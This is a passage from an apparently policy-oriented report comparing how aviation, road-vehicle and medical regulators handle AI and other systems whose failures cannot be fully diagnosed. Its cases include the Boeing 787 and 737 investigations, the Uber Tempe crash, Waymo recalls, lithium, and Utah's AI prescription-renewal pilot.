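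*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters, describes two further ideas. A separate oversight system could replace the absent person. And if an AI system clearly made flying safer overall, EASA could lower the system's required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic kinds of failure. If the post is accurate, the second idea would relax the position in Issue 2 and let a safety benefit replace some of the evidence about how a system was built. Critics of the precondition rule have been asking for something similar.

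### The American approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has moved more gradually. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles rather than a long list of objectives. The FAA wants to start with low-risk uses, work within existing safety rules and rely on standards that industry helps to write. It also separates systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in service, because test results for a system that keeps learning may soon be out of date.

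In practice, the FAA and EASA may end up with similar rules. At an FAA meeting in August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which write standards for the industry, presented a draft standard for machine learning. It covers only supervised learning that takes place before use, and makers can't use it if the safety assessment calls for anything above level C, which is essentially EASA's limit. The FAA and EASA have also agreed to regular leadership reviews on certification and flight deck automation, according to Ryan's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026).

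Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA) is less concerned about the novelty of AI. Its guidance treats AI as conceptually the same as any other way of developing a system, because what matters is having enough evidence of the right type that the output is safe (MAA, 2025).

### The 787's batteries

In January 2013, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Boeing 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later, another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after a battery failed in flight. Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, and the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000. At Boeing's rate, the chance of two such events by then was about one in 20,000, so the estimate was wrong. The FAA grounded the 787 in the United States, and other regulators did the same.

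The 787 returned to service in April, while investigators were still looking for the cause. Boeing had considered about 80 possible causes and designed protection against all of them. It changed the charger and added insulation between the battery's eight cells. It also put the battery in a steel box that would work whatever the cause, with a pipe that vented smoke outside the aircraft.

In late 2014, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that a short circuit inside one cell had made it overheat, and that the heat had spread to the other cells. Neither the NTSB nor its Japanese counterpart could establish for certain what had caused the short circuit. The box had already contained the damage from another overheated cell in January 2014, in a 787 parked at Tokyo's Narita airport.

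Regulators let people fly in an aircraft with a fault that nobody had fully diagnosed, but only after grounding it for three months. Engineers knew which component had failed and that the danger came from heat, smoke and fire. They could also make a battery fail on purpose and test whether the steel box contained the damage. An error by a neural network that misreads a runway is harder to contain, because the wrong output is still a believable number and engineers can't provoke every possible mistake on the ground. The best equivalent of the steel box is a separate check on what the aircraft does in response to the network's output.

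### The 737's rudder

The Boeing 737 is the less reassuring case. In March 1991, one rolled and crashed while approaching Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people on board. The NTSB closed its first investigation without finding the cause. In September 1994, another 737 crashed in a similar way near Pittsburgh, killing 132. More than 2,000 of the aircraft stayed in service while investigators looked for the cause.

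At first, the 737's record was almost the only substitute for a diagnosis. The aircraft had flown tens of millions of hours, and nobody had identified a defect that would justify grounding it. That record was evidence that the fault was rare, but not that it was gone, and crews could not learn from it what to do if the fault appeared.

Investigators made a breakthrough in 1996, partly because the pilots of a 737 near Richmond, Virginia, regained control after an unexpected roll and could describe what they had felt. Later that year, investigators chilled the valve that controls the rudder and injected hot hydraulic fluid, which made the valve jam. Boeing's engineers then realised that a jam in one part of the valve could make the rudder move in the opposite direction to the pilot's pedal. The valve had a second moving part as a backup, but it did not prevent this reversal.

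The FAA and the airlines took precautions while the crashes were still not fully explained. The FAA ordered a procedure for crews with a jammed rudder, and airlines had their pilots fly somewhat faster at low altitude, so that the controls on the wings could overcome a rudder stuck to one side. The FAA also ordered airlines to fit a redesigned rudder valve. In 1999, the NTSB concluded that a jammed valve had most likely caused the Pittsburgh crash, although it had found no physical trace of the jam. It revised its finding on the Colorado crash in 2001, ten years after the accident.

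A procedure for pilots is a weaker safeguard than a steel box because it works only if they recognise the problem and respond in time. After the first 737 MAX crash in October 2018, the FAA again relied mainly on a procedure while Boeing worked on new software. Investigators already suspected the faulty sensor reading. Regulators grounded the type only after a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people. The remedy chosen after the first crash was too weak, even though much of the diagnosis was available.

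The rudder investigation took so long partly because neither aircraft's flight recorder logged the position of the rudder or its pedals. Investigators had to infer those positions from each plane's heading, speed and altitude, and could not easily tell a jammed valve from a pilot's mistake. In 1997, the FAA ordered airlines to record many more measurements, up to 88 on newly built aircraft.

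## How do road vehicle rules treat failures that cannot be traced?

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, sets numerical targets for something close to diagnosability. Under the standard, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, makers must calculate what share of a system's hardware failures the system will detect or make harmless. The calculation does not cover a neural network's failures when all the hardware is working.

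### Counting broken parts

ISO 26262 sorts hazards into classes A to D, according to how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could regain control. A total loss of braking would usually be class D. For classes B to D, engineers calculate two percentages and compare them with these targets, which are only recommendations for class B:

| Hazard class | Single-point fault target | Latent fault target |
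|---|---|---|
| B | 90% | 60% |
| C | 97% | 80% |
| D | 99% | 90% |

A single-point fault can cause a hazard by itself. A latent fault, such as a failure in the circuit that checks the brake controller, goes unnoticed and does no harm until a second fault occurs.

Suppose the parts of a brake controller have a combined 1,000 faults per billion hours, and 8 of those would disable the brakes without any check catching them. The single-point figure is 1 − 8/1,000 = 99.2%, which meets the class D target. Of the other 992 faults, 120 are latent, so the latent figure is 1 − 120/992 = 88%, which is below the class D target for latent faults. If the engineers add a start-up test that finds half of the latent faults, the latent figure rises to 94% and the controller meets both targets.

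ISO 26262 uses "diagnostic coverage" to mean the share of faults that a check detects, not the share it diagnoses. If a check detects a corrupted memory cell and switches to a backup, the fault counts fully toward its coverage, even if nobody learns what corrupted the cell.

The late-braking car from earlier would do very well on these measures. Its processor and memory worked correctly when the network missed the trailer, so the collision would not count as a hardware fault. ISO 26262 covers software mistakes separately, with rules for how people specify, write and test software, and those rules have the same problem with learned weights as aviation's rules do.

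A similar percentage for networks, such as the share of wrong outputs that a monitor catches, would vary with where the vehicle drives. Engineers can estimate chip failure rates from long experience, but a network's errors depend on what it encounters. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of errors caused by bad weather and none of those caused by trailers. If trailers cause 1% of the errors and bad weather causes the rest, the monitor catches 98% overall. In a city where trailers cause 20%, the same monitor on the same network catches 79%.

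### Hazards without faults

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers systems that are dangerous even though nothing in them has broken. The danger may come from a gap in the specification or a limit on what the system can do. The standard calls whatever exposes the weakness, such as a bicycle trailer, a triggering condition.

The standard classifies situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Engineers try to reduce the known hazards by redesigning the system or restricting its use, and they search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving. They then have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. This process requires the third depth of diagnosis, the feature of the scene, for every hazard they find, but it can't require any diagnosis of hazards that are still unknown.

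ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both standards to AI in vehicles. It covers training data, choice of model, testing, error analysis and monitoring in service. Makers who follow it combine the results into an argument that the AI is safe enough. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO issues when a field is too unsettled for a full standard.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, is not specific to cars. It sorts AI into three classes:

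- Class I: developers can build and review the AI under existing safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently.
- Class III: nobody can yet identify such methods.

Under the report, the scrutiny an AI needs also depends on its use, so a network that steers a car needs more than one that helped engineers design the car. A small decision tree might belong in Class I. A large network that recognises cyclists probably belongs in Class II, if its maker can show that extra tests and an independent brake keep the risk under control. The class depends mainly on whether people have adequate methods for controlling the risk, so a network doesn't automatically fall into Class III just because nobody can trace its decisions through the weights. The report only gives guidance and sets no requirements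 that a maker could fail.

### What regulators require

Regulators increasingly ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A draft UN regulation on automated driving would require a safety case, tests, an audit of how the company manages safety, and monitoring once the cars are in service. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote planned for June. If the vote passes, governments will have six months to object, so the regulation would come into force around January 2027 at the earliest.

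Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. It also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find out what went wrong, without assigning blame. Ministers planned to allow pilot self-driving taxi services from spring 2026 and to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

The United States does not require federal approval before a vehicle is sold. Makers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which cover parts such as brakes and lights but not how well software drives. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2026, would require a safety case. Meanwhile, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, relies mainly on crash reports and recalls.

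American law allows the government to require a recall without a diagnosis. In 1975 a federal appeals court heard a case about pickup truck wheels that kept collapsing. General Motors blamed owners for overloading their trucks. The court ruled that a significant number of failures in ordinary use could establish a defect, and that the government did not have to identify the engineering cause. This protects the public when a maker can't or won't explain a failure, but it also means a recall doesn't show that anyone has found the cause.

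The recorders that the law requires would not help much. A typical American crash recorder stores five seconds of speed, braking and similar data, sampled twice a second. In 2024, NHTSA decided to require 20 seconds of data, sampled ten times a second, on later models. Both versions would show that the car braked late for the cyclist, but not that the cyclist was missing from the car's list of objects. UN rules for automated lane keeping require a record of when the system was on and when it asked the driver to take over, which mainly establishes who was driving. Investigators need the company's own logs to find out more.

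### The crash in Tempe

They had those logs after the first death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving test car. On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo running Uber's experimental software hit her at 39 miles an hour. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB reconstructed what the software had recorded:

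| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Detected her by lidar, a laser sensor, and classified her as "other" |
| 4.2 | Classified her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Returned to "other" and planned to steer around her |
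| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, but held back from braking |
| 0.2 | Began to slow down and sounded an alert |

The car had detected her from about 110 metres away. At 44 miles an hour, braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in 28 metres, so late detection was not the problem.

The NTSB traced the delay to several design decisions. Whenever the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object with no history of movement. The designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. And to avoid braking for false alarms, they had made the software wait one second after detecting an emergency. If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared from the start of that second, it would have hit her at roughly 16 miles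 an hour.

Investigators could reach these findings without explaining why the perception system classified the pedestrian as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. Uber removed the one-second wait and changed the software to keep an object's history and allow for people crossing anywhere. In a simulation of the crash, the new version started braking more than four seconds before impact.

Uber's software was driving on public roads with a fault nobody had yet diagnosed, and Uber relied on one operator's attention to contain it. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it criticised Uber's weak safety procedures. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with that system on, the car avoided the pedestrian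 in 17 and slowed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. A company that tests software with unknown faults needs a safeguard, such as this braking system, that works when both the software and the operator fail.

Uber stopped its road tests after the crash. It resumed in December, at low speed and with two employees in each car.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's recent faults have caused far less harm, and its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the company has had trouble making its repairs last. The best documented example involves school buses, which American drivers must not pass while children are getting on or off. Waymo's cars would stop for a bus and then set off again too soon.

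Waymo traced this failure quickly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote, its cars are designed to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of others, and the software in some stopped cars then determined that they were in the way and should move. Waymo recorded the first such event on 22 September, identified the behaviour in October and had updated every car by 17 November.

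That diagnosis identifies both the faulty component and the change that introduced the fault. Yet a year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 of the cars, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the repair. The agency wants to know whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replies that it has had no school bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026).

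According to the repair argument, reliable correction requires finding the cause. The school bus case is consistent with that, but it suggests that finding one cause may not be enough. A car can pass a bus because its software treats the bus as an obstruction, because it fails to detect the flashing lights, or for a reason nobody has thought of. Engineers who remove the first cause may see the same failure again.

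Waymo's diagnosis of why its cars entered closed freeway lanes was vaguer from the start. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, including a better response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco area drove between cones into closed lanes. This time, the company restricted freeway driving "until the root causes could be identified and appropriately addressed", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

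The report attributes the behaviour to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first is a planning fault and the second a perception fault, and they need different repairs. The field for describing the cause is blank in both this report and the school bus report, although in the school bus report Waymo explained the cause under another heading. Waymo's update addressed both possible faults and made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

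*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The last three came after another update, on 6 November, that should have reduced the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). One car also tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic.

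On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, which Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* counts as the second halt of the year. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) attributes the ban to repeated construction-zone incidents. The department did not need to know why the cars kept entering closed lanes to impose the ban. It lasts until Waymo corrects the problem, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*.

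Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and the other concerned closed freeway lanes. The first followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had finished the update for this recall on 6 November. The closed-lane recall still had no fix on 30 November.

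Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, but there were only eleven. If each had carried a one in five chance of a collision, there would still have been a 9% chance that none of them led to one. The people at risk include road workers on foot.

The counts also don't show whether June's update helped. There were 13 incidents in the spring and 11 in the autumn, but the fleet had grown, and the comparison means little without the number of freeway miles driven or construction zones encountered in each period. ITF recommends that authorities require such exposure data along with incident reports, and near-miss reports where relevant. With this data, a regulator could at least tell whether a repair had halved the incident rate or done nothing.

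In June, the safety engineer Phil Koopman criticized Waymo's response to incidents involving school buses, flooded roads and construction zones. *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* says that in all three cases the company made a quick fix, kept operating and then had more incidents. Koopman doubts that a company can track all hazards well enough to steer its cars around them. Waymo describes its recalls as standard steps in refining its technology.

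Koopman's criticism fits some restrictions better than others. Keeping cars away from mapped construction zones fails when a zone is missing from the map, but keeping them off freeways altogether works whatever the cause of the fault. The drawback is mostly longer journeys, because the cars can still use city streets. Waymo would have had a strong case for operating with an undiagnosed fault if it had kept the broader restriction until it could show, over many varied closures, that the repair worked. Instead, it returned to freeways after about five weeks and in effect tested the repair on public roads.

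### Modules and single networks

Koopman also asks whether Waymo's fixes keep failing because of a move to end-to-end machine learning, which has no separate modules. He offers no evidence, and the evidence in Waymo's own reports is mixed. In the flood case, a car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) could state this only because the system had recorded the detection separately from the decision. The "and/or" in the construction report suggests that detection and decision were less clearly separated in that case.

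Uber's software was divided into modules, which helped investigators trace the failure. The perception module passed labelled objects to the prediction module, which passed likely paths to the planning module, and the NTSB could read each message. If a single network had turned images into steering and braking, the log might have held only the sensor data, the late braking and a very long list of neuron activations. Investigators could still have rerun the scene without the bicycle, or with Herzberg on a crosswalk, and might have found that both changes made a difference. It would have been much harder to find out that the system kept discarding its record of where she had been.

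On the other hand, that fault arose at the boundary between two modules, because engineers had chosen badly what to pass on when a label changed. A single network has no such boundary, although it might learn an equally bad rule that nobody could read.

Tesla favors a single network over separate modules. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, argued in October 2025 that information gets lost between modules, and that nobody can write rules for every trade-off a driver makes, such as whether to go through a puddle or briefly cross into an empty oncoming lane. He said the network can still produce a three-dimensional picture of its surroundings, and explanations in words, for engineers to examine. Waymo takes a middle position. It trains its components together but has them pass each other readable information about objects and the road. Waymo said in December 2025 that this allows a separate layer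 to check the car's planned path.

The usefulness of Tesla's additional outputs depends on how they relate to the driving. The part that controls the brakes may not use the picture, so engineers have to test the picture like any post-hoc explanation, by changing the scene. Waymo's readable information is better evidence to the extent that the planner relies on it, but the same doubt applies if the planner also receives signals that nobody can read.

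Modular driving software doesn't guarantee that a failure can be diagnosed either. In March 2023 a driverless car made by Cruise ran into the back of an articulated bus. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* reports that Cruise found a model had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had rejected lidar data that showed the correct position. The same article describes phantom braking, in which cars brake hard for no obvious reason. By May 2022 NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it from owners of two Tesla models, and cars from many other manufacturers did it too, at a time when most driving software was still modular. When the article appeared in 2023, the cause was still unknown and the cars were still on the road.

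## How does medicine treat tools whose workings are unknown?

Drug regulators knowingly approve some drugs whose mechanisms are unknown. Under US labelling rules, a drug's prescribing information includes a section on its mechanism, where the manufacturer must say if the mechanism is unknown. This is probably the best precedent for critics of the rule that an AI system must be diagnosable before it is used, because medicine has managed such drugs for decades. How much it supports them depends on how closely software resembles a drug.

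### Approving a drug without a mechanism

Since 1962, companies that want to sell a new drug in the United States have had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it works, usually through controlled trials. Researchers randomly assign patients to get either the drug or a placebo or existing treatment. If the groups are large enough, they will be similar in age, severity of illness and even factors that nobody thought to measure, so a clear difference in results is probably due to the drug. Researchers can draw that conclusion without knowing how the drug acts. The FDA then weighs the benefit against the harms seen in the trials.

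Trials are better at finding common harms than rare ones. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, the rate is probably below one in 1,000 by the 3/n rule, but a million users could still include up to 1,000 cases. Manufacturers therefore have to report adverse reactions after approval, and the FDA can add warnings, restrict a drug or take it off the market.

Restricting a drug's use is sometimes enough to contain its harm, even when nobody understands how the drug causes it. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The FDA approved it in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, 12 years before researchers identified the protein through which it causes them. Patients could get it only through a programme that required contraception and, for women who could become pregnant, regular pregnancy tests. Doctors could contain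 the harm because they knew exactly when the drug was dangerous. Similarly, a taxi company that knew its cars braked late for trailers could keep them off certain routes.

### What doctors know about lithium

Lithium is a standard treatment for bipolar disorder. The psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that it calmed patients with mania, and the FDA approved it for mania in 1970. Trials have since shown that it also reduces relapses. Lithium blocks several enzymes that help pass signals inside nerve cells, including GSK-3 and inositol monophosphatase. Researchers still don't know which of these effects steadies a patient's mood, or why some patients respond very well and others hardly at all.

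Doctors know much more about how the body handles lithium than about how it works. The kidneys remove lithium in much the same way as sodium, so patients retain more of it if they eat very little salt, become dehydrated or take certain diuretics. This matters because the useful dose is close to the poisonous one. Doctors usually aim for roughly 0.6 to 1.0 millimoles per litre of blood, and signs of poisoning often appear above 1.5. They can therefore use a blood test to see when to lower the dose.

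In the late 1940s, American companies sold lithium chloride as a salt substitute. Doctors did not yet understand that people on low-sodium diets were the most likely to retain lithium. These people were the main customers, and several died. Tests on people who ate a normal amount of salt would have given little warning.

Nobody can explain why lithium works, but doctors can usually establish why a patient has lithium poisoning, treat it and prevent it from happening again. That meets this report's definition of a diagnosis, which weakens lithium as a precedent for using systems that cannot be diagnosed. An AI system would be comparable if engineers could not explain its successes but knew what caused its most dangerous failures and had a measurement that warned of them.

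### London's argument

The philosopher Alex John London used lithium as an example in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He also pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Medical knowledge of causes is often incomplete or mistaken.
2. Where it is, testing whether a treatment works is a better guide than having an explanation of why it should.
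3. The same is true of AI tools in medicine.
4. Putting explanation ahead of tested accuracy may therefore harm patients.

A plausible explanation of why a drug should help does not guarantee that it will. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, and that the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats. Many prescribed the drugs for that reason. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, whose results appeared in 1991, the drugs more than doubled the death rate even though they suppressed the extra beats. Of the 755 patients who took one of the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

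London wants evidence that a system is accurate for a particular purpose, and limits on using it for anything else. This standard is stricter than trusting a process that is right most of the time, as reliabilists do. It would also have ruled out using the pneumonia model to decide whom to send home, provided somebody noticed that this was a different task from predicting deaths under usual care.

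His argument succeeds against the view that a tool's workings must be understood before it can be worth using. It is less successful against the repair argument, because the third premise assumes that a trial can be as informative about software as about a drug.

### Where software differs from a drug

A lithium carbonate tablet sold today contains the same compound as one sold in 1970, so more than 50 years of evidence concerns the same drug. Software changes much more often. The FDA lets device makers get some changes approved in advance by submitting a plan that describes each change and how they will test it. This avoids a full review for every update, but someone still has to show that the old evidence applies to the new version.

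A drug's effects also depend mostly on biology that people share, and doctors know many of the reasons patients differ, such as age, kidney disease and other drugs. An AI model can depend on things unrelated to biology, such as how a hospital records its data. Epic, which makes record systems for many American hospitals, sells a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing and the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At an alert level within Epic's recommended range, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis.

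Drug trials usually test a drug in much the same way doctors will use it. Many AI tools, by contrast, have been tested only on stored records. Most AI devices reach the US market after their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which often requires no trial with patients. Drug trials do not match practice perfectly either, since they often exclude pregnant women and people with several illnesses, and doctors can prescribe an approved drug for a purpose that no trial has covered.

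Diagnosis is also more useful for software than for drugs. When doctors discover why a drug harms some patients, they can lower the dose or stop prescribing it to those patients, but nobody can correct the molecule and send the new version to everyone who takes it, as engineers can with software. London's comparison leaves out this difference. The comparison supports using an opaque tool that stays the same, has passed trials in hospitals like those that will use it, and remains under observation. It gives much less support to using one that changes every month.

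### Software whose basis a clinician can review

US law treats some medical software differently according to whether clinicians can check its advice. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the rule, which Congress passed in 2016 as part of the 21st Century Cures Act. Software is not a medical device, and so avoids FDA review, if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
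- It works with medical information, such as a diagnosis, a lab result or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a clinician's decision about a patient and does not direct it.
- It lets the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the clinician does not rely mainly on them.

If software that gives advice on treatment fails the last condition, it counts as a device and the FDA can examine it. Opacity therefore brings more scrutiny but not a ban. A network that reads X-rays is a device however well its maker can explain it, because it analyses images. Software that gives treatment advice directly to patients is also a device.

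The FDA recommends that software makers identify the inputs, describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, and point out missing or unusual data for the patient. It does not expect clinicians to follow a calculation through a model's weights. In one of its examples, software suggests what to do after a mammogram. The maker discloses that it trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics, but not which parts of the patient's record the software uses, how the test cases differed from the training cases, or which variables most influenced the advice. A clinician cannot review the basis for that advice, so the software counts as a medical device.

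A second example is software that ranks depression treatments by searching a database of clinical studies, without using a neural network. It also fails the test because it does not show the full studies or identify those that best match the patient. Its maker could fix this by publishing these details, so a tool can fail because its maker withholds information, not only because its workings are unknown.

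Software can meet this condition without being diagnosable. In its recommendations for the condition, the FDA does not ask makers to prove that the variables they list actually determined the advice, so a misleading post-hoc explanation might pass. An engineer would also need far more than a plain-language summary to repair the software. The condition concerns whether clinicians can disagree with the advice for good reasons, but in trials, clinicians followed biased advice despite seeing explanations, which suggests that many will not disagree even when they should.

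The FDA calls this problem automation bias and considers it worse in an emergency, when nobody has time to weigh other information. Software for urgent decisions therefore cannot meet the fourth condition, so an alarm for sepsis or stroke is always a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA moved this rule from the third condition to the fourth in January 2026 without changing its overall approach, and that the FDA still has not defined which decisions are urgent.

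Under another, more lenient change made in January, the FDA generally won't enforce device requirements on software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The guidance is not binding, but makers who ignore it risk selling an unauthorised device.

### What the regulator examines

For software that does count as a device, the FDA published draft guidance in January 2025 on what makers of AI-enabled devices should submit and how they should manage changes. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* on 2 October 2026 that finalising the draft was among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months. The draft relies on model summaries, overall accuracy and results for different groups of patients, according to LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) in *The Clinician's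 Veto*. This evidence helps a regulator decide whether a device works on average, but it does not explain why the device was wrong about one patient.

Opaque devices have reached the market even without a final document. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. A government spokesperson told the publication in September that none of them used generative AI, which produces text or images. The consultancy Innolitics lists one authorised product in which a language model talks to patients, but describes it as "a deterministic protocol on the inside". If that is accurate, the medical decisions are made by fixed rules that engineers can check line by line.

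Generative AI is harder to test because it can receive almost any question and give almost any answer. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is neither guidance nor a change of policy. Its main idea, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), is to assess such devices for competence, much as medical boards assess doctors. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that a device would first take standardised tests and then face more realistic checks, such as talking with actors playing patients or running alongside doctors without affecting care.

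This is a practical version of the double standard argument, and it has the same weakness as any human examination given to a machine, since skills that go together in people may not go together in software. The FDA's list of things to test partly addresses this objection. Examiners would rephrase questions, repeat them, hold long conversations and check whether the device can detect gaps in its knowledge. They would also require more evidence for riskier tasks, so starting clot-dissolving drugs after a stroke would require more than prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection.

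The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies get devices authorised, strongly supports this because monitoring can find failures that no earlier study would predict. But it may find them slowly. Suppose a device gives 100,000 answers a month, one in 2,000 is dangerously wrong, and clinicians review a random 1% of them. They would have a 39% chance of seeing a dangerous answer in the first month and a 95% chance within six months, by which time about 300 patients would have received one. Monitoring is therefore a good reason to approve a device slightly earlier if it starts with few patients, but a much weaker reason if it starts with millions.

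### Explanations in British safety files

Two National Health Service standards require health software in England to have a safety case and a hazard log. Gigiu (2025) points out in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* that these standards were written for software with predictable logic and do not define what evidence of explainability an AI system needs.

The medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, has been exploring such questions in a programme called AI Airlock, where makers test AI devices under its supervision. According to Gigiu, evidence from the pilot suggests that makers of generative systems should explain how the model works in general and give a rationale for each output, so that others can trace and audit what it does. The rationale would help an investigator only if it matched what the model did, and models' written reasoning often leaves out factors that determined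 the answer.

Gigiu proposes that makers fill the gap by adding the results of explanation tools, such as SHAP and heatmaps, to their hazard logs and safety cases. One advantage is that hospitals already keep these documents. However, SHAP can do no better than guessing at how a flexible model would respond to a change in its inputs, so a safety file full of SHAP charts might look thorough but prove very little. The file would be more convincing if the maker had changed the inputs and recorded how the model responded.

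### Prescribing without a doctor

Most of these rules assume that a clinician makes the final decision, but Utah has begun to test prescription renewals without one. On 6 January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The pilot covers 192 drugs for illnesses such as diabetes, high blood pressure and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The system can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it.

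State and federal laws do not technically allow AI to refill prescriptions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived its requirements and that the FDA signalled it did not plan to intervene. The main safeguards are a limited list of drugs, automatic referral of some cases to a doctor, and doctors' review of the first 250 patients. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) also requires that patients be told they are dealing with generative AI.

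In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a doctor. Doctors who reviewed the recommended renewals agreed with 91% of them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports that agreement rose to 97% after a second review. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent review. In August, doctors were still checking the system's work.

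Yesil, a doctor, adds that agreement shows only that the system followed the usual procedure, not that patients were safer or unharmed. There were also too few patients to learn much about rare harm. Even if none of the first 250 patients was harmed, the true rate of harm could, under the 3/n rule, be as high as 1.2%, or about one patient in 83.

Utah's Medical Licensing Board demanded an immediate shutdown in April, but the state kept the pilot running, according to Medical Economics (2026). The American College of Physicians (2026) later wrote to the board to urge strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians. One dispute concerns what patient information the system receives. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the system should need access to a patient's existing health record. If a patient's kidneys have started to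 fail and the system's inputs don't show it, the system may renew a drug that has become dangerous. Investigators could diagnose that error from a log of the inputs, without looking inside the model, and could prevent similar errors by supplying the missing information.

### What prescribers want from such a system

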